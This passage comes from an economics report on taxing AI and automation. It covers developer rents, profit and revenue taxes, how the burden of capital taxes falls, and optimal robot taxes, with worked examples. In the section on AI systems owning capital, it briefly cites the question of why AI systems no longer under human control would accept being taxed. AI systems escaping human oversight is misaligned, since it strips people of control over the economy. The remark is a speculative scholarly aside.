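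Wossnig wrote in June 2026 that the leading model developers were still losing money. OpenAI was reportedly spending well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue and did not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. A profits tax collects nothing from a company while it is losing money, and it may collect little in the first profitable years because the company can deduct earlier losses.

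The gains of firms that use AI are harder to see. Growiec and colleagues write that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing except in narrow uses such as coding, and suggest that firms need time to reorganise their work. If they are right, few firms can have earned large rents by adopting AI early.

### A lasting rent for model owners, or none

The two 2026 modelling papers make opposite forecasts about who will profit once AI does most of the work. Wossnig simulates an economy in which robots work alongside routine workers and AI computing alongside office workers. Savers invest in whichever machines earn more, and they build so many that the return after accounting for wear falls to about zero. A tax on the profits of robots or ordinary companies then raises little money.

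The foreign company that owns the AI model does better. It charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that office workers and AI produce together, or about 13 per cent of the country's output every year. Local firms deduct the fee as a business cost, so the country does not collect corporate tax on it. Wossnig presents the fee as an illustrative assumption, based on research which found that the average US firm's markup over the cost of an extra unit rose from about 21 per cent in 1980 to about 61 per cent in 2016. Other economists dispute that finding.

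Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of AI software to end up with almost nothing. In their model, production needs hardware, K, and thinking, S, which people and AI software supply together. Output is

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

where α sets the weight of hardware. They assume that θ is negative, which means that neither input can easily make up for a shortage of the other. Once AI can do every kind of mental task, developers can copy the software onto all available hardware, so thinking becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck. The table shows what happens with α at one half, θ at −1 and one unit of hardware, if each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output.

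| Units of thinking | Output | Hardware's share of income | Thinking's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 1% |

If a hundred times as much thinking less than doubles output, and the suppliers of thinking earn far less in total than they did before, a token tax would eventually raise very little. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that software's share may rise sharply for a while before it falls, so the tax could raise useful sums in the meantime.

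This result depends on developers supplying as much software as the hardware can run. If a single company owned all the software and could copy it for free, it would earn the most in the table's example by supplying one unit, which would bring it half of output, or 0.50. With 10 units it would earn 0.17, and with 100 only 0.02. The hardware shortage that makes software nearly worthless under competition gives a monopolist a strong reason to limit the supply of software.

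The forecasts therefore differ mainly because the economists make different assumptions about competition between developers. Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power out of their model and assume that each input's pay roughly follows its contribution to output. In Wossnig's model, the developer collects its quarter however common AI becomes. When he lets competitors catch up, the fee shrinks, and with full competition it disappears, as in Growiec and colleagues' model. If developers instead gained pricing power as AI spread, and AI took over a growing share of production, the fee could approach half of output.

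The two papers disagree less about hardware than they seem to. Hardware owners can receive nearly 100 per cent of income without earning rent, because most of that income may pay for wear and the normal return. Competing firms can always build more machines, so neither model gives hardware owners a lasting rent. In Wossnig's model, the return falls to zero because households save fixed proportions of their income and wealth, however low the return. Investors who insisted on a normal return would stop investing before it reached zero.

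Current profits do not match either forecast well. Nvidia sells hardware, but its profit probably comes from designs that competitors have not matched. Wossnig assigns this kind of rent to model owners, but here a hardware seller earns it. In a variant of his model, robot makers also charge for the designs and software inside their machines, and the total rent doubles to about a quarter of output. A tax on the physical robots still does not capture that rent.

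AI developers already compete with one another. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of strong models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying the developer. Wossnig reports that these models led the download charts by early 2026. An American developer can charge more than the cost of running its model only if customers think it is sufficiently better than the free alternative. A permanent fee of 13 per cent of output therefore looks doubtful, although a developer that stays well ahead could earn a large rent for years.

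### Taxing profits above the normal return

Korinek and Lockwood write that, in theory, a government can tax rent alone with a cash-flow tax, a profits tax with full expensing and no deduction for interest. The government must also treat losses the same way as gains, because success is uncertain.

For example, ten developers each spend $1 billion on a new model. Nine fail, and a year later the tenth earns $10.5 billion. Investors who backed all ten have earned 5 per cent, only the normal return, but the winner reports a profit of $9.5 billion. If the government takes half of the winner's profit above a 5 per cent return and gives the failed developers nothing, the investors get back less than $5.8 billion of their $10 billion, and nobody will fund the next ten developers.

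A 50 per cent cash-flow tax with refunds avoids this. The government pays half of each developer's costs, $5 billion in total, and collects half of the winner's $10.5 billion. The investors put up $5 billion and receive $5.25 billion, so they still earn 5 per cent. The government also earns only a normal return, as it should, because there was no rent. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it difficult in practice to treat losses and profits equally, and large refunds to loss-making companies would probably attract some that exist only on paper.

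An excess-profits tax needs no such cheques. The company subtracts a fixed return on its capital from its yearly profit and pays a high rate on what is left. If Nvidia paid an extra 20 per cent on everything above the generous normal return calculated above, the tax would raise about $54 billion a year at current profits. The fixed return is hard to choose. Suppose the tax office allows 5 per cent, but investors in a risky project require 10. A project expected to earn exactly 10 per cent has no rent, yet a 50 per cent tax on the five points above the allowance would leave investors with 7.5 per cent, so they would not invest.

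If tax officials cannot tell income from land and other fixed factors apart from the normal return on capital, they have to tax both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood also find that, when consumption taxes cannot raise enough revenue, the best shared rate is higher than the best rate on capital alone, because taxing fixed factors does not reduce their supply. The best rate rises further if a few people own most of the fixed factors.

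A tax on innovators' rents could also reduce innovation, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that taxing the very largest returns would reduce it much. They suggest that Bill Gates would hardly have worked or invested less if he had known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. This is a plausible guess about one founder, but it is less convincing for investors who spread their money over many companies, because they rely on a few enormous successes to pay for the failures.

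### Taxing revenue and licence fees

Profit taxes also fail when companies move profit abroad. Wossnig points out that a British customer of OpenAI contracts with its Irish or American company. The customer deducts the fee and OpenAI reports the income outside Britain, so Britain doesn't collect corporate tax on that money. This is less of a problem for the United States with American developers, since one US company's deduction is usually another US company's income. But a developer could still reduce its US tax by moving its patents or model weights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

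Countries that import AI could instead tax the developer's sales to local customers, because profits are easier to move than customers. Britain has charged a 2 per cent tax on the revenue of certain digital services since 2020. Amodei has suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from the use of AI models, according to Wossnig. That levy would take less than 5 per cent of the profit of a company that keeps 67 cents of each dollar of revenue, but 60 per cent of the profit of a reseller that keeps five cents. A developer that loses money would also have to pay.

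A token tax is a worse way to tax the same rent. Wossnig repeats two objections from the commentator Dave Friedman. Developers decide how their software divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the tax by using fewer, larger ones. Token prices have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens would be a 10 per cent tax at a price of $10, but after one such fall the price would be 5 cents and the charge 20 times that.

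The other option is a withholding tax, which the customer deducts from the licence fee before sending it abroad. Wossnig compares these taxes in a country that imports its AI. In his model, the foreign developer spends much of its fee on shares in local companies, so the table also shows how much of the country's capital foreigners own at the end of the simulation.

| Tax | Revenue, share of output | Capital that foreigners own |
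|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

The levy raises more than the robot tax, but only part of it falls on rent. At a 10 per cent rate it raises 3.7 per cent of output, so it covers income worth 37 per cent of output. Only 13 percentage points of that are rent. The rest pays for computing, and suppliers in a competitive market would pass much of that part of the levy on to customers.

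The withholding tax falls only on the licence fee, but tax treaties often cap such taxes at between a few per cent and about 15 per cent. At a rate of 10 per cent, it would raise about 1.3 per cent of output in Wossnig's model, enough to pay every resident an equal amount worth about 1.3 per cent of output per person.

Developers can respond to both taxes by changing where they record the fee. Wossnig finds that moving the computers abroad makes no difference, because the tax depends on sales to local customers. But if the developer can record some of its income in another country, the combined revenue from these taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. He also simulates a developer that offers less AI in the country when it keeps less of the fee. Output ends up about a fifth lower than without the taxes, and revenue is 5 to 25 per cent lower than if the developer had not responded.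 Revenue still rises with each increase in the levy up to 40 per cent, but Wossnig limits how much damage the taxes can do each year, so his model may miss the point at which a higher rate reduces revenue.

### Creating a rent or removing it

A government can also create a rent and collect it. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries would limit the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens in equal dividends. Companies would have to buy permits before building, which makes the charge harder to avoid than a tax on later profits. But the revenue comes from keeping machines scarce, so customers would pay more for what the machines produce. The permits are closer to a robot tax than to a tax on existing rents.

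Governments could instead reduce rents by enforcing competition law or shortening patents. Korinek and Stiglitz explain that shorter patents let competitors copy an invention sooner, which lowers prices but weakens the incentive to invent. They also show that a government could keep long patents and use a tax on capital to compensate workers, as long as the tax does not reduce the supply of capital too much.

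Lower prices would help high-spending households more than a basic income would. Suppose an AI company earns a rent of $100 per person. If competition lowers prices enough to remove the rent, a household that spends twice the average gains $200 per person, and one that spends half the average gains $50. If the government taxes the whole rent and shares it equally, both gain $100 per person. Korinek and Stiglitz make a similar argument for spending the money on low-paid workers. However, lower prices do not require the tax office to find the rent, and they also reach customers in countries that could not tax the company.

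## Saving, capital flight and wages in the long run

An ordinary capital income tax, unlike a tax on rent, gives owners a reason to invest less. They bear the tax at first, but over the following years they can save less or invest elsewhere, and workers may then pay part of it through lower wages.

### A 25 per cent tax when savers insist on 4 per cent

Economists usually show this with a Cobb-Douglas economy, in which output is Y = K^a × L^(1−a). K is capital, L is labour, and a is capital's share of income, which stays the same however much capital there is. If a is one third, each dollar of capital brings in a third of Y/K a year.

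Suppose savers require a return of 4 per cent a year after tax, and capital of all kinds, including buildings, loses 6 per cent of its value to wear each year. Firms keep investing until the last dollar of capital brings in 10 cents a year. At that point capital is worth 3.33 times yearly output (capital's share of output, one third, divided by 0.10).

The government now takes 25 per cent of the return on capital after wear. To leave savers with 4 per cent, capital has to earn 5.33 per cent after wear, which raises its cost, including wear, from 10 to 11.3 per cent. The ratio of capital to output falls by 12 per cent, to 2.94. Output per worker is (K/Y)^(a/(1−a)), which here is the square root of K/Y, so it falls by 6 per cent. Wages stay at two thirds of output, so they also fall by 6 per cent.

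The table applies this to an economy that produces $90,000 per worker, and adds two cases in which savers are less demanding.

| | No tax | Savers accept any return | Saving elasticity of 1 | Savers insist on 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | $300,000 | $300,000 | $268,400 | $248,600 |
| Output per worker | $90,000 | $90,000 | $86,700 | $84,500 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $60,000 | $57,800 | $56,400 |
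| Savers' return after tax | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Tax revenue per worker | $0 | $3,000 | $3,200 | $3,300 |

If savers insist on a 4 per cent return, the wage falls by about $3,600 and the tax raises only $3,300 per worker. Workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue, and a basic income would share it with people who have no job. If savings fall by only 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in the return, the wage falls by $2,200 and the revenue more than covers the loss. If savers accept whatever return they get, the owners pay the whole tax.

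The column in which savers accept any return also describes the first year of any such tax, before the capital stock has time to change. The results in the last column require capital per worker to fall by 17 per cent. With wear of 6 per cent a year, that would take three years if nobody replaced worn-out capital, and much longer in practice.

Savers might insist on a fixed return for two reasons. The first is their degree of patience. In many economic models, a household lives forever and always values next year's spending slightly less than this year's. It runs down its wealth when the return is too low to make up for that impatience and builds wealth when the return is more than enough, so only one return can last. Real families may not behave like this. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (2022) models households that move up and down the wealth ranking, and finds that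 the long-run response of capital to a tax is large but finite. It also describes this response as much more uncertain than the short-run one, which mostly captures tax avoidance.

The other reason is that savers can invest abroad. If they can earn 4 per cent elsewhere, they will not accept 3 per cent in a small country.

### Who bore corporate taxes in US states and German towns

If capital moved freely and firms earned no economic rent, local corporate taxes should fall entirely on people who cannot move. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar (2016) tested this on US states by measuring how wages, rents and the number of businesses responded over a decade to changes in state tax rates and in the rules that divide a company's profit between states. They estimated that firm owners bore roughly 40 per cent of the tax, workers 30 to 35 per cent and landowners 25 to 30 per cent.

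The owners' share is high because many firms do unusually well where they are. A brewery next to its best customers will stay after a small tax increase that would drive away a warehouse with no local ties. The exact split is less certain than it appears, because it depends on a model of how firms choose locations. Clément Malgouyres, Thierry Mayer and Clément Mazet-Sonilhac (2023) later argued that the data alone could not identify the shares.

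Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch (2018) studied the German municipal business tax, the same tax Dedola and colleagues used to study shop prices. They matched 6,800 tax changes in towns over 20 years with records of individual workers' pay. Workers bore about half of the tax. Low-skilled, young and female employees bore more than others, which is a problem if the tax funds a basic income meant to help people with low pay.

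The effect on German wages also depended on how firms set pay and how easily they could shift profits elsewhere, which suggests that capital flight was not the only cause. Where workers have bargained for a share of the firm's rent, a tax on that rent leaves less to share, and their pay may fall even if the firm invests as much as before.

The two studies divide the tax among different groups, and neither counts consumers, so their shares cannot be added to the roughly half that Baker and colleagues assign to shoppers. Both also cover local taxes. A national tax is harder to escape, so it should push wages down less. Even under a local tax, workers bear a third to a half of the tax, far less than in the last column of the table, where they lose more than the whole revenue.

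### What coordination between countries changes

If every country taxed capital at the same rate, savers could not avoid the tax by investing abroad. They could still save less, so the result would probably lie between the two middle columns of the table. Coordination can therefore prevent some of the wage loss, but not all of it.

A country acting alone can get some of the same protection by taxing its residents on their capital income wherever they earn it. A resident who moves money into a foreign fund still owes the tax. Foreign investors do not owe it, so they are still willing to fund local machines for 4 per cent, and local wages need not fall. This works only if the tax office knows about the foreign fund. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, cite research suggesting that closer cooperation between tax authorities has made it harder to hide income and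 assets abroad. A corporate tax or a robot tax applies where the machine is, so investors can avoid it by putting the machine in another country.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a global minimum tax on companies, and EU countries began to apply it in 2024. If a group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million pays less than 15 per cent on its profits in some country, another country can collect the difference. The rules exempt profit equal to a percentage of payroll and of physical assets, eventually 5 per cent of each.

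The packing robot owes $3,750 on its $15,000 of yearly earnings under a 25 per cent tax at home. Without the minimum tax, a firm could save all of that by moving the robot to a country with no profits tax. Under the minimum tax, the firm can exempt $5,000, or 5 per cent of the robot's price, and owes $1,500, or 15 per cent of the other $10,000, so moving saves $2,250. Since the exemption is about the size of a normal return, the minimum tax falls mainly on rent, and countries can still use low taxes to attract ordinary factories. It also covers fewer companies than the agreement suggests, because in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company from its main provisions.

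Some economists think much more coordination will be necessary if machines take over all work. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would then be almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this argument mixes several separate questions, including who actually pays capital taxes. In the worked example, workers pay through lower wages because they need capital to be productive. If nobody worked, there would be no wages to cut, so that part of the objection would not apply.

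### Taxing a machine that does the same job

The worked example assumes that capital makes workers more productive, as a lorry does for its driver. A packing robot does not make a packer more productive. If robots and packers do equally good work, as in Leone's model of the robot market, and warehouses use both, a packer has to cost the same as a robot, $35,000 a year, because warehouses would otherwise switch to whichever was cheaper.

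A 10 per cent tax on the purchase raises the robot's user cost from $15,000 to $16,500 and its full cost to $36,500. Warehouses can now pay a packer $1,500 more before robots become cheaper, and competition for packers raises their pay by that amount, or 4.3 per cent. The robot's owners pass on the whole tax, as savers did in the Cobb-Douglas economy, but here the tax raises the pay of the people who compete with the machine instead of lowering wages.

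This only works while firms use both packers and robots. If packers still cost $50,000 and warehouses are replacing them as fast as they can, a 10 per cent tax leaves the robot far cheaper and does not raise packers' pay. If the tax is already high enough to remove every robot, raising it further has no effect.

Somebody also has to pay for the higher wage. Suppose the tasks that robots can do account for 10 per cent of the economy's production costs, and robots do half of them. The tax then raises total costs by 0.43 per cent. Half of the increase goes to the workers who do the same tasks, and half goes to the government. If owners of capital can get their usual return abroad, the other workers bear the whole cost. If their pay makes up 55 per cent of total costs, it falls by about 0.8 per cent in real terms. A robot tax can therefore help packers at the expense of nurses, drivers and engineers,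 although a basic income would return some of the money to them.

Most capital, including office buildings, power lines, railways and machine tools that need an operator, makes somebody's work more valuable, as a lorry does for its driver. A general capital income tax therefore lowers wages in the long run if it reduces investment. Robots and AI agents can replace one group of workers while helping another. The same server might run software that answers letters in place of a clerk and software that helps a doctor read scans, so a tax on computing hardware would raise the clerk's pay and lower the doctor's.

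There is little sign so far in the overall figures that capital has replaced labour in general. Bastani and Waldenström report that labour's share of national income, after subtracting depreciation, was between 70 and 90 per cent in most rich countries in both 1995 and 2021. The share fell somewhat in the United States, a notable exception. A stable share is consistent with a Cobb-Douglas economy, but the figures end before firms began to use generative AI widely.

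### Robots that reduce the saving that pays for them

*Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2020) examines what happens when robots lower the wages that people save from. In its model, working adults save part of their pay and live on those savings in retirement. They can invest in ordinary machines, which raise wages, or in robots, which are perfect substitutes for workers and lower wages. They choose whichever earns the higher return, so in the end both earn the same.

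Ordinary machines and robots earn the same return only if savers buy them in a fixed proportion. Output is K^a × (N + P)^(1−a), where K is ordinary machines, N is workers and P is robots, measured by the number of workers they can replace. With a at one third, savers buy robots until there is one unit of ordinary machinery for every two units of workers and robots combined. From then on the wage stays constant, because savers buy enough robots alongside new ordinary machines to cancel the rise in wages those machines would cause. Savings come only from wages, so they stop growing too, and the economy stagnates. The same technology can produce endless growth in models where one long-lived household also saves out of its income from capital.

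The model still predicts stagnation after several changes, including one in which parents leave money to their children. Gasteiger and Prettner present the result as a warning that an assumption about who saves can reverse a forecast, and do not claim that stagnation is likely. Rich households save much of their capital income, which is a reason to doubt that robots would depress investment in this way.

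A robot tax helps a little in their model. It moves savings from robots towards ordinary machines, which raises wages, and the government pays the revenue to working-age adults, who save part of it. In a simulation where robots are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, the best tax rate is 55 per cent. But at any tax rate from zero to 400 per cent, output per worker changes by less than 0.2 per cent, and the tax raises less than 0.05 per cent of output. In an economy that produces $90,000 per worker, that revenue is less than $45 a year per worker. The effects are small largely because robots make up less than 1 per cent of the simulated capital stock, so the result is weak evidence about an economy full of robots.

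Gasteiger and Prettner also assume that capital cannot leave the country, and they think their results on the tax hold only for a very large group of countries acting together, such as the whole OECD. They add that in a model where firms pay for their own innovations, a robot tax slows technological progress and leaves later generations poorer.

### The argument for not taxing capital at all

Kenneth Judd (1985) and Christophe Chamley (1986) found that a government should eventually reduce its tax on capital income to zero, a conclusion that shaped tax advice for decades. Judd's version was more surprising because it held even if the government cared only about workers who owned no capital.

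In the worked example, savers require a 4 per cent return, and that return plus the replacement of worn-out capital uses up 10 per cent of the capital stock's value each year. Workers get the rest of output, as wages or as tax revenue that the government can pay out to them. Their total is largest when the last dollar of capital adds 10 cents of output a year. Firms already invest up to that point without a tax, so a tax that reduces investment lowers workers' total. In the table, it falls from $60,000 to about $59,700.

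A second argument concerns savers, because a 25 per cent tax that cuts the yearly return from 4 to 3 per cent compounds over time. Relative to spending today, it makes spending 30 years from now 34 per cent more expensive and spending 60 years from now 79 per cent more expensive. The tax works like a sales tax whose rate rises every year, a design few people would choose.

Both arguments are about the distant future. In the first year, workers in the example gain $3,000 and lose nothing. If a fifth of the remaining adjustment took place each year, a worker who discounted the future at 4 per cent a year would gain about $6,000 overall, counting the permanent loss at the end. This is consistent with Chamley and Judd, whose models allow high taxes early on and who argued that the rate should fall to zero in the long run.

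Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the best tax on capital need not fall to zero in the long run, even in those same models. The result depends on how people react when they learn that their savings will earn less in future. Some save less because saving is less worthwhile, while others save more because they need a larger sum to pay for their later spending. If the second reaction is stronger, which economists generally consider more realistic, a government can announce that capital taxes will rise, and owners will save more in the meantime. The extra capital raises wages for many years, so the best plan for workers in Judd's model is a tax that keeps rising.

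If the two reactions cancel out, the best long-run tax is constant. At the discount rate Straub and Werning use, it is about 5 per cent of wealth a year, or roughly half of the net return. If the first reaction is stronger, the tax falls to zero, but in some cases it takes centuries to drop below 1 per cent of wealth a year, which is roughly equivalent to the 25 per cent tax in the worked example. In Chamley's model, the tax can stay at its legal maximum for ever if the government has enough debt.

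The reply is a better argument against a zero tax on capital than for any particular rate. In Judd's model, the rising tax eventually shrinks the capital stock to the lowest level that can support the government's spending, and workers' consumption falls towards zero. The plan is still the best one in the model because this happens after generations of higher wages. No real government could commit to a tax schedule for 200 years, and few voters would choose this one. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, traces the disagreement to Judd's unstated assumption about how saving responds to tax.

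Straub and Werning acknowledge that their analysis does not apply to models that limit the tax on capital only in the first year, so the zero-tax results from those models survive. But models that add more features of real economies often favour taxing capital. In a model by Kina and colleagues (2023), summarised by Bastani and Waldenström, people face uncertain wages and capital helps skilled workers more than unskilled ones. The best tax on capital income in that model is 60 per cent, compared with 48 per cent if capital helps both groups equally.

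### A consumption tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood reach a more practical conclusion with a model in which people differ in earning ability and initial wealth. The government can tax wages, consumption and capital income, and it pays out the revenue equally to everyone as a basic income. They prove that the government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax without leaving anyone worse off.

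The proof relies on the fact that a constant consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a single 20 per cent levy on the wealth that people already have. (Someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods either way.) The consumption tax does not discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend their money now or in 30 years. Owners of capital still pay it when they spend their wealth.

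Consumers pay a consumption tax openly, which is what critics of an automation tax object to, but paying out the revenue as a basic income changes who gains. If the average person spends $40,000 a year, a 10 per cent consumption tax funds an equal payment of $4,000 to everyone. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $2,000 in tax and is $2,000 better off, while someone who spends $200,000 pays $20,000 and is $16,000 worse off.

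The proof requires that people can borrow freely and that each person's earning ability never changes relative to everyone else's. Automation breaks the second condition, since a translator whose work AI takes over loses earning ability relative to other people. Korinek and Lockwood note that without these conditions the reform might hurt some people. The levy on existing wealth also falls on pensioners who paid income tax on their savings and now pay again when they spend them. *Optimal taxation and the Domar-Musgrave effect* (2023) finds large long-run gains from replacing most of the tax on wages with a consumption tax, but warns that people would first have to consume less while the economy built up capital, and that the gains might not justify this hardship.

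Korinek and Lockwood also show how much a tax on wages could raise. If labour supply has an elasticity of 0.5, the tax can raise at most half of output when capital's share of income is one third, and 18 per cent when capital's share is 80 per cent. US governments currently collect about 25 per cent of output in all taxes. If automation moved most income to capital, taxing wages could no longer pay for today's public spending, let alone a basic income.

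Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 per cent to replace all US taxes, and a large basic income would push it higher. At high rates, more people buy things off the books or do work at home that they would otherwise pay for. If this limits how high the consumption tax can go and no one earns wages any more, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax on capital income is above zero. A very small tax barely changes saving but immediately moves money from rich to poor. The damage grows roughly with the square of the rate, so at some point it outweighs the benefit.

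In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer ask what workers would choose by majority vote during a wave of automation. If workers can vote for a partial basic income, they prefer in the long run to fund it by taxing capital at a higher rate than labour.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future, in which AI systems own the capital and humans consume little of what it produces. A consumption tax would then raise little, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 per cent. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that humans no longer controlled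 would let anyone tax them. He is less worried about taxing capital while humans remain in charge. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits, and he thinks such taxes may make people more willing to accept the economic system, which could outweigh the lost investment.

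## When slowing automation is worth its cost

The objection to automation taxes is that every machine they prevent is a loss. The best-known argument for this comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government with good enough taxes on what people earn and buy should not also tax what firms use in production. Economists who want to slow automation generally accept the proof and argue that real governments, or real markets, do not meet its conditions.

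### The case against taxing inputs

A robot is an input, something a firm buys only to make something else. The AI tokens a bookkeeping firm buys are also inputs, but the tokens someone uses to chat with an AI model at home are not. A tax on an input changes people's incomes and the prices they pay, and it also changes how firms produce. The government can change incomes and prices directly by taxing pay and products, so the change in production methods is a loss with no added benefit.

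Suppose a sorting robot does a job for $1,000 a year less than a worker. Using it lowers sorters' pay by $300 in total and raises other people's incomes by $1,300. The government could make up the sorters' loss by cutting their taxes by $300 and raising everyone else's by $300 in total, which would leave the others $1,000 better off. A robot tax that keeps the robot out would also protect the sorters' pay, but nobody would get the $1,000.

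Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that welfare programmes can already deal with inequality, and that productive technologies make them "easier to implement, not harder". Such technologies do make the programmes easier for a government to afford, but it might still not pay the sorters, and a robot tax has some appeal to people who expect that it would not.

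Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that the government can tax each kind of work and each product at its own rate, and that it taxes away any rent. They also assumed that markets otherwise work well, so that nobody is involuntarily unemployed and firms bear the full cost of what they do. Each argument for slowing automation drops one of these assumptions.

### Redistribution towards routine workers

Real income taxes depend on how much people earn, not on their occupation, so the government cannot tax sorters at a lower rate than engineers who work part-time for the same income. If it taxes high earners heavily to help low earners, some high earners will work less to qualify for the lower rate. Raising the wages of low earners relative to high earners reduces this problem, because the government then needs to redistribute less through the income tax. Bastani and Waldenström credit Hisahiro Naito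 (1999) with showing that a government may therefore want to interfere with production.

A robot tax can narrow the wage gap because robots replace people in routine jobs and make many other workers more productive. In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) model a long fall in the cost of automation under the current US tax system and find a large rise in inequality. Young people in the model can choose their occupation, but older routine workers cannot switch. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until those older workers retire, then drop the tax to zero. A permanent tax would encourage young people to train for jobs that robots do more cheaply. The result depends on older workers being unable to change jobs and on the government being unable to compensate them by occupation.

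Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici (2014) had already applied this reasoning to equipment in general, which helps skilled workers more than unskilled ones. They found, as Bastani and Waldenström report, that the tax rate on equipment should be at least 27 percentage points higher than the rate on buildings. US law instead taxes equipment far more lightly than commercial buildings. Moving to the recommended rates would be worth about 0.4 per cent of lifetime consumption, or $160 a year to someone who spends $40,000.

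Uwe Thuemmel (2023) adds non-routine manual workers, such as cleaners, who often earn less than routine workers. A robot tax that raises routine workers' pay can then narrow the gap between them and higher earners while widening the gap between them and lower earners. In his model, the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheap. But most of the gain comes from adjusting the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other capital adds almost nothing.

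Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) derive a formula for the best robot tax without assuming a particular model of how robots affect wages. The formula uses estimates of how much robots have changed pay at each level of the wage distribution, and it gives a small, positive tax. The gains from the tax are small if the government has already set the income tax well, and under some conditions the best rate falls as automation spreads. The formula holds only for small changes from today's economy, so it is a poor guide to an economy in which AI does most of the work.

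The models all assume that a tax office can tell a robot from other equipment. Jonas Loebbing (2022) assumes that it cannot, and finds that a more progressive income tax has some of the same effect as a robot tax. It gives low-skilled people more reason to work than it gives high-skilled people, so firms choose technology that suits low-skilled workers. Bastani and Waldenström conclude that robot taxes are not a plausible part of a well-designed tax system in the near future. The small gains in these models support that conclusion, because the harm from a few badly drawn definitions could exceed them.

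### When AI replaces office work

AI may affect wages differently from robots, because much of the work it can do is well paid. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) extends Slavík and Yazici's model to an economy with cognitive and manual workers, ordinary capital and AI. In their model, ordinary capital raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and AI lowers it. As long as cognitive workers earn more, AI narrows the gap, so the government should subsidise AI and tax ordinary capital. If AI pushes cognitive pay down far enough, the government should instead tax AI and subsidise ordinary capital and manual work.

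Growiec and colleagues say the policy reverses when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, but their proofs assume that nobody can switch between cognitive and manual work. In the proofs, the policy reverses when manual workers would prefer the hours and income that the government intends for cognitive workers. This probably happens only once manual work pays better, well after the first office workers decide to retrain for manual jobs. The proofs show whether to tax or subsidise AI but not at what rate, and a basic income does not change that choice.

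There is little evidence on whether AI narrows the wage gap. Bastani and Waldenström describe a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent. Almost all of the gain went to inexperienced and low-skilled staff. The study compares people who do the same office job, so it cannot show how AI affects the pay of office workers relative to plumbers.

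### Taxes that already favour machines

Acemoglu and colleagues want to slow automation because they think the tax system has already sped it up. They start from US tax rates in the 2010s, which they put at 25.5 per cent on labour and 10 per cent on equipment and software. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still uses their figures.

By their estimate, the best tax rates would be 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital. Adopting them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent, raise employment by 4.02 per cent, and make people better off by the equivalent of 0.38 per cent of consumption. Diamond and Mirrlees's result implies that an automation tax would then be unnecessary, because firms responding to wages and machine prices would already make the right choice about what to automate.

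An automation tax is the second-best policy if the government cannot change the other two taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a rate of 10.15 per cent, so that firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 per cent. A warehouse would not install the sorting robot, which saves 2 per cent, but it would install a packing robot that saves 30 per cent. Employment would rise by 1.14 per cent. If the government could also lower the tax on capital, the best combination would be a 12.9 per cent automation tax and a cut in the capital tax from 10 to 8.39 per cent. The lower capital tax would encourage firms to use more machines in tasks where machines have a clear advantage, and the automation tax would discourage firms from automating tasks where that advantage is small.

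These rates depend heavily on how people respond to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds to tax about as strongly as the supply of labour does. They add that employment is already too low because of labour-market frictions, such as bargaining that holds wages above what unemployed people would accept. If savers instead insisted on a fixed return, the best tax on capital would fall towards zero and much of the bias would disappear. The government in the model must balance its budget every year. Acemoglu and colleagues also show in a companion paper that an automation tax can help even when the other taxes are set at the right rates, if labour-market frictions are worse in some tasks than in others.

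### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

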